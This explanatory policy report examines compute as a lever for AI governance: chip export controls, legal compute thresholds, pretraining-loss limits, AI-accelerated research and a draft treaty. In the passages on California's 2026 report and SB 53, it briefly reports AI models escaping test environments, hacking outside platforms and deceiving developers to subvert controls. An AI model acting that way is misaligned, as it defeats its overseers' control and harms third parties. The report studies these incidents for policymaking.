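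Critics of the controls, such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would rather keep China dependent on American computing. Supporters reply that the United States has a limited period in which its lead in compute matters most, because AI may soon do much of the work of developing better AI. Rhodium Group modelled both policies. Its estimates show how many times as much compute the United States would have in 2030 as Chinese firms:

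| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting from US cloud companies | 5× | 3× |
| Strictly enforced controls | 17× | 5× |

At any given rate of Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But if strict controls caused China's production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under both policies. Strict controls would still give the United States a larger lead, though only for a few years, because Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the lead to 12-fold in 2027.

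There are two reasons to doubt that the controls will undermine themselves this decade by spurring Chinese chip production. First, China's government is already trying to do without American chips to encourage domestic production, so selling more of them might not make the country dependent. Second, Huawei already has customers and motivation, but it is short of memory and advanced manufacturing equipment, which the controls also restrict and which more demand can't quickly supply. Large sales of American chips would relieve China's chip shortage at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

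The effect of chip controls on efficiency is harder to establish. A developer with few chips has a strong reason to use them well, and Hugging Face connects changes in China's chip supply with the growing use of efficient open-weight models. But developers everywhere save money by becoming more efficient, and American companies have made large gains without a chip shortage. Nobody has shown how much of the Chinese progress would have happened without the controls. To the extent that the controls encouraged it, they had a drawback beyond China, because Chinese companies published many of the resulting models and methods for anyone to use.

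Both sides are therefore partly right. The controls, especially those on memory and manufacturing equipment, have kept Chinese chipmaking years behind, but they have also given China a stronger reason to catch up. They have delayed China's AI capabilities much less. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year even though the United States had far more compute. They did not quite match them, but Wang puts the American lead at only six to nine months in November 2026, and Raschka's comparison of open models suggests about three. Because these short lags developed while Chinese companies could smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models, they are poor evidence of what well-enforced controls would achieve.

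### Many chips for many copies, few chips for one

Once a model exists, the number of chips its owner needs depends on how the owner wants to use it. A company with millions of customers has to run many copies, as does a country that wants AI to take over a large part of its office work or military planning. Reasoning models need still more hardware because they produce long answers. Controls on chips can limit all of these uses, even when the restricted side's models are as good as its rival's.

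Parrack illustrates how such an advantage in total compute could become a larger advantage in running AI systems. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment and China would have 0.5. The United States would then have 17 times as much compute for running AI systems.

If AI systems do the research, more compute could also speed it up. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that with equally capable AI researchers the American developer could work about 1.9 times as fast. Speed would rise roughly with the square root of compute, because research does not divide neatly into tasks that many AI systems can do at once, so a ninefold advantage would make research about three times as fast. Whoever controlled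 the chips would therefore still have considerable influence over the pace of research.

That influence could undermine itself. Barnett warns that models that can automate AI research could rapidly improve algorithms through inference alone. The developers with the most chips would probably find the new methods first, but once the methods spread, everyone would need fewer chips to train a dangerous model.

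Chip controls offer little protection when a single copy of a model is enough to cause harm. The leading open models fit in the memory of 13 H100s, so even a cluster small enough to go unmonitored under the draft treaty could run them. Barnett accepts inference on existing models because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. If somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it, and he thinks containing the danger might then be prohibitively difficult. Regulators would have a better chance of containing it if the dangerous task needed so much reasoning that only a large cluster could finish it in a useful time.

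Export controls do even less to limit a published model, because anyone outside the restricted country can run it on unrestricted chips. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the American lead in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread. A control designed to limit what Chinese companies can train does not stop American or European companies from offering the resulting models to their customers.

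### How soon do frontier capabilities reach home computers?

The leading open models are too large for a home computer. A high-end gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, about a thirtieth of what they need, so the three-month lag of the best open model does not apply to consumer hardware. To get similar abilities at home, people generally have to wait for a developer to produce a much smaller model.

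Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card could run models that matched the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier. The true lag may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them for well-known tests. The estimate is also more than a year old, and both frontier and small models have improved a great deal since. But if the lag is still about a year, governments have little time after a dangerous capability appears at the frontier before controlling its use would mean monitoring private computers.

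They would have a better chance of stopping the small model before its release, because a computer that can run such a model could not have trained it. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B fits on a gaming graphics card in compressed form, but a single H100 running at 40% of peak speed would need more than sixty years to train it. To finish in a month, a developer would need about 760 H100s.

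## What has happened to the compute thresholds written into law?

Most laws that use compute set a compute threshold rather than limit anyone's chips. A threshold works only while the models that most deserve attention are above it. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were below the threshold in California's law.

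### The thresholds and what they trigger

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy. The order is no longer in force, but the threshold remains in use because California, New York and Illinois adopted it. The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower.

| Law | Threshold | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
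| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training runs, security measures and safety-test results | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
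| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much as in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Takes effect in January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

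The three state laws define a frontier model in nearly the same way. The Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must still publish basic facts about it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

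Illinois went furthest on enforcement. Its law is the first in the country to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

### How legislators removed the ways to adapt

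Earlier drafts of the state laws had more ways to keep up with efficiency gains. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have started with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million. From 2027, a new state agency would have set the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill also had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model it already covered.

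SB 53 replaced it a year later. In response to the bill's opponents, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust its definitions by regulation, excluded models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to the same committee's analysis of SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend changes to the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Only the Legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

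New York made a similar change. Its original law, signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model. Amendments in March 2026 removed that provision and a $100 million cost condition, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The distillation provision was the only part of the state definitions aimed directly at the access effect. For a distilled model, the current laws count only the compute used to train that model.

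The European Commission has more freedom, because the AI Act lets it change the threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't.

This freedom matters because a threshold can become outdated before the law containing it takes effect. California legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 10-fold a year, a threshold written into a bill on that timetable is already 3 to 10 times too high for its original target when the law takes effect.

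### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the standard defence of these laws in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. They argue that a threshold should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations of those models should decide which safety measures a developer must take.

Compute suits this limited purpose because it tends to rise with capability and a developer can calculate it before training begins. A company therefore knows in advance whether the law will apply, and a regulator can check the figure against the developer's hardware and electricity use. A compute threshold also doesn't require an agreed definition of intelligence. The calculation takes little work, so the many developers far below the threshold can easily establish that they are exempt.

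SB 53 sets similar standards for its own revision. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether that determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Any replacement for training compute has to meet these three standards reasonably well and also identify the right models.

A compute threshold used as a first filter should catch too many models rather than too few, provided that the duties it triggers are light. The developer of a harmless model that gets caught has to do some paperwork, and a later evaluation can clear the model, whereas a dangerous model that is missed may not be evaluated at all. This argument is weaker for laws that attach expensive audits or restrictions directly to the threshold.

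### Too many models and too few

A fixed threshold misclassifies more models over time. Growing budgets push more models above it, including ones that are no longer remarkable, while better algorithms let developers build equally capable models below it.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the first effect by extrapolating the growth of training compute. They expected, with 90% confidence in each range, 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number of new models above each threshold growing every year. A rule written for a handful of models would then cover dozens, and regulators would have to divide their attention among them.

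Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. For the forecast to hold, developers would have to release at least 20 more a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To reach even the bottom of the forecast range for that threshold, developers would have to release about a dozen such models every year until the end of 2028. Nobody outside the companies can make an exact count for 2026, because developers rarely publish training compute.

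Critics of regulation, like its supporters, can underestimate how quickly algorithms become more efficient. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian Reason Foundation praises SB 53's limited scope but warns that a static threshold will miss powerful new models while still flagging older, inefficient ones. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition up to 2019. Nearly every estimate for language models is faster, so the problem is more urgent than the foundation suggests.

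### Claude models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and that many had used considerably less. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong that quotes the announcement. It therefore counts roughly the same operations as the state laws do.

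This is much better evidence than earlier outside estimates, because Anthropic knows how much compute its own training runs used. It also fits Epoch AI's earlier, speculative estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold too. GPT-5 came out the month before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's threshold may have missed one of the most capable models in the world from the day it became law.

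"Most" allows for exceptions, which probably include the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of training runs, guesses in backslashN's discussion that several versions of Claude Opus were below 10^26 FLOP but that Claude Fable 5.0, Anthropic's top model when it came out, took about 3 × 10^26. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models near 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Nesov infers his figures from prices and hardware, and the article gives no calculation for Sacks's figure. But both estimates are consistent with McCandlish's statement, and if they are right, the threshold still covers the largest models.

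The threshold might not cover new models as capable as Fable 5.0 for long. Nesov thinks algorithms that became available in 2026 roughly tripled the capability that a given amount of pre-training compute produces. If so, a developer using them could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP, right at the threshold.

In the discussion, backslashN considered the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because unmonitored hardware might soon be enough for a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Although the disclosure shows that a legal threshold can miss frontier models, it is not evidence that anyone could train them in secret. At 30% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP still occupies 20,000 H100s for more than six months, and a cluster of that size would be difficult to hide.

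Large models may also have helped produce the efficient ones. Nesov considers it possible that one version of Opus learned partly from the larger model behind Fable. If so, a company without a larger model of its own could not have repeated the result with the same compute. This would be a reason to count the larger model's compute too, which New York's original law tried to do by covering distilled models.

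### What California's law does about them

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains a single model above 10^26 FLOP, even if most of its models are smaller. If Nesov's guess about Fable is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue is far above $500 million. But the law's main duties, which are the safety framework, the reports on new models and the summaries of risks from internal use, cover only the company's frontier models. A Claude model below the threshold can be among the most capable on the market without any of these duties applying to it. Anthropic may still publish the same information voluntarily, as it did before the law.

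The gap also affects incident reporting. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents that involve its frontier models. It is "encouraged, but not required" to report those involving other models, according to AGORA's text of the law. The law's opening findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. They don't mention models at the frontier that fall below the compute threshold.

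California began to reconsider the law within a year after it took effect. On 18 November 2026, the state released a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after what the governor's office described as dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage of development, wider incident reporting, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

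A lower threshold alone would not bring most such incidents into the reporting system, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it both subverts the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke out of a test and hacked another company's server without hurting anyone, the incident could fall outside this definition even if the model's training had taken 10^27 FLOP. The recommendation to widen incident reporting addresses this gap.

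### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's call for federal safety legislation in late November started a dispute over a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Sacks objected on 30 November that such a rule would cover developers of less capable systems. These companies would find compliance harder to afford than Anthropic or OpenAI would, so the rule could protect the largest laboratories from competition.

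The objection has some force, but a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $50 million at 2024 cloud prices. University groups and most start-ups spend far less than that when they train from scratch. If the price-performance of chips keeps growing by 49% a year, however, the same run will cost about $15 million after three years, and Sacks's description of the companies affected will become more accurate.

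The state laws could also cover smaller companies that modify another developer's model, because they count the compute from the original training run along with any later changes. Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. A lower threshold would raise this question for many more companies, including some that spend only a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning. Legislators could exempt modest changes to models that another developer has already reported.

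The burden depends largely on which duties the threshold triggers. With a revenue test like California's, a start-up above 10^25 FLOP would mainly have to publish a short report and tell the state about critical incidents. The expensive duties, such as audits and detailed risk assessments, would fall on the largest laboratories. Sacks's argument is much stronger against a law that imposes the same duties on everyone above the threshold.

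AB 1, a California bill that Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 operations and place evaluators inside frontier developers (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supports the bill, says its meaningful restrictions would affect only frontier laboratories.

A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover most of the Claude models that the present law misses. It would also cover GPT-5 if Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right. But it would still miss the eight leading open-weight models for which Epoch AI has estimates. A tenfold reduction also offsets only about two years of algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year, or one year at 10-fold. It is a reasonable change if legislators expect to revise the threshold again soon.

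### Thresholds that move

A law could lower its threshold automatically, for instance by a factor of three every January. Developers would know the threshold years in advance, and the calculation would remain as simple as it is now. The rate would be hard to choose, however. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10-fold a year, a threshold that fell 3-fold a year would be more than ten times too high after two years. If efficiency improved more slowly than the threshold fell, the law would cover more and more harmless models. A schedule that an agency can correct each year would be safer than one that continues until the Legislature intervenes.

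Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that rises with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep the number from growing, but it would make the problem of efficient models worse, because one company's inefficient training run could raise the threshold enough to exempt its more efficient competitors. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks's figure suggests, the threshold would be 10^26 and would miss the same Claude models.

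A threshold in effective compute would correct for this. In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised new evaluations after every 4-fold increase in effective compute. Such a threshold works best inside a company, where researchers can compare a new algorithm directly with the old one. Regulators would have to compare companies, whose efficiency can differ by a factor of up to 61, according to the MIT study of developers' "secret sauce". A single national figure for efficiency would ignore these differences, while separate figures would require each company to reveal, or at least prove to a regulator, how efficient its secret methods are. Companies would also have an incentive to understate their efficiency.

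### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly than counting its training compute. A regulator might require safeguards for any model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, however much compute its developer used. That rule would cover efficient models that a compute threshold misses and exempt inefficient ones that turn out to be harmless. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess whether their models reach capability thresholds, but the developers define those thresholds themselves in their safety frameworks, and the duty applies only above 10^26 FLOP.

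Capability tests do badly on the three standards in SB 53 when used as a first trigger. A developer cannot know the result before training, and by the time somebody tests the finished model, a thief may already have copied it. Good tests are also expensive and complicated. Outsiders need access to the model to verify the results, and evaluators can miss abilities that a different prompt or further training would reveal. Developers who want to pass can tune their models to known tests or teach them to refuse the questions.

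Screening could reduce the cost of evaluating models. Developers of all but the smallest models could run a short standard set of tests before release, and only models with high scores would need a full evaluation. Screening would cover models like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index with about an eleventh of the compute. It would also require many more companies to test their models, so it would face a version of Sacks's objection.

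### The size of the developer

Revenue is easy to verify, and a company knows last year's figure before it starts training. Revenue also indicates which companies can afford an audit, but it gives little information about a model. A revenue test alone would cover every large company that trains any AI, and it would miss a young laboratory with rich investors and few customers.

A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, is meant to close this second gap with a longer list of criteria. These include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training compute above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that a commission could adjust. The initiative separately requires that the company's systems have frontier capabilities, because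 no measure of size can establish that.

Spending on a particular model is a better indicator of its danger than the developer's total revenue, but a spending threshold also goes out of date. To cover a model, New York's original law and SB 1047 both required more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $500 million at 2024 prices. If price-performance grew by 49% a year and cloud companies passed the savings on to customers, the cost would fall below $100 million after about four years. Models trained with that much compute would then become exempt, even if algorithms had not improved.

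SB 27, another bill introduced in California on 7 December, would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to AI that improves itself, and have the state's emergency services office adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill would still cover five companies however cheap training becomes, but a sixth could build an equally dangerous model and remain outside the law.

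### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. For each token of a test text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors OpenAI's progress. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they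 can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He proposed voluntary commitments, but a law could use the same measure.

Its appeal follows from the scaling law L = a × C^(−b). Solving it for compute gives

C = (a / L)^(1/b)

so, for a fixed reference algorithm, each value of the loss corresponds to one amount of effective compute. A developer whose algorithm is ten times as efficient reaches that loss with a tenth of the operations, and reaches the limit just the same. Nobody has to estimate how fast algorithms are improving. A member of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but called it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to explain a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

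Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most important is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan used, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's later o3 also had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

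Kaplan also warned that developers could easily evade a limit by adjusting training to make a model's measured loss worse without making the model less useful. And if a rule limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

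The scores for GPT-4o and o3 are strong evidence against using loss alone. The state laws have an advantage here because they count the operations used for reinforcement learning. Loss also has practical problems as a legal trigger. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so a regulator would have to convert their figures to a common unit, such as loss per character. It would also have to measure every model on the same secret text. To check a model's loss, outsiders would need access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which companies seldom release. Developers could usually tell in advance whether a model would reach the limit by forecasting its loss from smaller runs, but a regulator would have to trust the forecast.

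Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each addition covers something that loss misses but is harder to measure than a count of operations.

### Which triggers need scarce compute?

A threshold in physical operations picks out the right models only while dangerous capabilities take an unusual amount of compute, and a regulator can check a developer's reported figure only while large training runs need visible clusters. Lowering the threshold every year can keep it on the right models for a time, but each reduction brings in smaller clusters that are harder to check. A threshold in effective compute has the same verification problem, because any estimate of effective compute starts from a count of physical operations.

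Spending tests also work only if compute is expensive. Revenue tests depend indirectly on compute being scarce, because they are based on the assumption that only large companies can build dangerous models. A small company with low revenue would be exempt however dangerous its model was.

If compute were cheap and plentiful, capability tests and pretraining loss would still identify a dangerous model, but a regulator could use them only on models it knew about. Today a regulator can list the companies with enough chips to train a frontier model and ask each for test results. Without that list, it would have to rely on developers to come forward, or find out about a model after its release. If the developer had published the weights, the regulator could not recall the copies even if the model then failed a test.

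## Can the loss of leverage be slowed?

Researchers test most new algorithms by training models, so a government that limits compute may also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines its limit. The evidence suggests this effect is weak unless the limit is very tight. Proposals to preserve leverage therefore combine a limit on training with other measures, such as restrictions on research, a cap on the compute companies use for research, or better tracking of chips.

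### How much compute does algorithmic research need?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their direct predecessors. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, he added up the compute used to train every model for that paper and noted the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

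Some of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 running at 40% of peak speed could repeat them in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, a method for dividing a training run among GPUs, required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

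Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. They could have developed about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half with eight H100s. He concluded that caps on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. By this measure, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored are enough for a good deal of research.

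The figures could be too low, because published papers leave out failed experiments and later researchers often use much more compute to confirm that an idea works in large models. They could also be too high, because researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware used will be about 1,000 H100s. Looser caps might then slow research too.

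Barnett suggests that a tight cap could also backfire by pushing researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and that help small training runs most. Those methods would do the most to bring dangerous capabilities within reach of unmonitored clusters.

Counting innovations gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) instead considered how much compute each one saved, and reached a more hopeful conclusion for compute controls. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed several families of language models and tested some innovations on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three innovations that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Those that help only in large training runs, nearly all of them the transformer and its derivatives,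 reduced it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Josephson estimates that these account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain in efficiency, and expects hardware controls to slow progress by making such breakthroughs harder to find and confirm.

However, Barnett notes that researchers developed the transformer on eight GPUs. Researchers may be able to discover an algorithm without a large run, even if it needs one to deliver its full benefit. Josephson's argument applies more strongly to confirming ideas than to finding them. For example, multi-query attention, which saves memory, looked unimpressive when researchers tested it on small models in 2019 and became important only as models grew. Under a tight cap, researchers might have many promising ideas but no reliable way to tell which would work at scale.

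Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers have. If so, a cap of 16 chips would seriously hamper such experiments, but a cap of 1,000 would not.

Davidson (2026) returned to the question in November in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where he examines whether AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms while the supply of chips stayed about the same. In that case, the part of measured progress that came from training runs getting larger would disappear.

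Davidson thinks this part is probably small. In his invented example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the company measures a gain of about 3-fold. Testing the 2025 and 2026 algorithms at 10^25 FLOP might show a gain of 2.5-fold. The two results are close because compute only tripled between the measurements. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, so compute would grow even less between measurements. Companies could show how large this part is by publishing the results of both methods.

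If Davidson is right, freezing training runs at their present size would leave most algorithmic progress intact. His argument doesn't extend to a deep cut in compute, which would force developers back to a scale where some of their best methods hardly work.

### AI that does AI research

Algorithmic progress may also be speeding up because AI systems now do part of the research. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

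Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

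Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithmic progress must have sped up even more than the progress of the models as a whole. Suppose that training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing 3-fold a year, so that effective compute grew 9-fold. If the pace doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, as much as it used to grow in two. If training compute still grows only 3-fold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, as much as it used to grow in three years. Cotra estimates that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before.

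A lasting change of this size would shorten the time before a large training run fits on hardware that nobody monitors. The table shows the effect on the earlier example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today and a cluster of 16 H100s running for a year:

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Fall in compute needed per year | Years until the run fits |
|---|---|---|
| Half the historical pace | 1.7× | 11.3 |
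| Historical pace | 3× | 5.7 |
| Twice as fast | 9× | 2.8 |
| Three times as fast | 27× | 1.9 |

The immediate danger is probably smaller than the lower rows suggest. METR studied one leading company, mostly through tasks with clear answers. A small developer benefits from that company's algorithms only after they spread, so secrecy slows the loss of leverage for now. It would no longer do so if employees, thieves or published papers revealed the methods.

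Research also needs compute for experiments, and faster researchers need more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. If AI multiplied labour by ten and research compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If research compute also rose tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli argues that counting this extra research compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but training compute is separate from the compute a company spends on experiments.

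This makes research compute more useful to control than it used to be. A government can't interview thousands of copies of a model or forbid them to work on certain topics, as it can with human researchers, but the copies and the experiments they design all run on chips. In Tadepalli's model, halving research compute slows progress by 27% even if labour doesn't change. However, the exponents in that model are assumptions, and AI might learn to get more from each experiment.

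### Banning research along with large training runs

MIRI's draft treaty is the most restrictive of the proposals. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs above 10^22, and put clusters of more than 16 H100s under supervision. It would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps developers evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues argue that if only compute were limited, capabilities would keep rising through better algorithms. If the research ban halved the historical pace of algorithmic progress, it would take more than eleven years, instead of less than six, before the run in the table could fit on 16 H100s. A ban would also make sudden breakthroughs less likely, including different approaches to AI that need far less compute.

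Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from a permitted list, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of banned research.

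The treaty would require large sacrifices. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could legally repeat even that run. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but the world would give up more capable general models, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues also expect losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead in AI, and some risk that inspections would leak secrets or that governments would abuse their new powers. They accept these losses because they believe the alternative carries a substantial risk of human extinction, so the treaty is hard to justify to readers who think that risk is remote.

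Many people would also object to the ban as an attack on scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research and that the ban could have negligible effects outside AI. The nuclear comparison is only partly convincing. Few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to design a warhead, but a cheaper way to train models is useful to hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses. The ban would also be harder to enforce, because researchers could have developed half of the innovations Barnett examined on eight GPUs, which are much more ordinary equipment.

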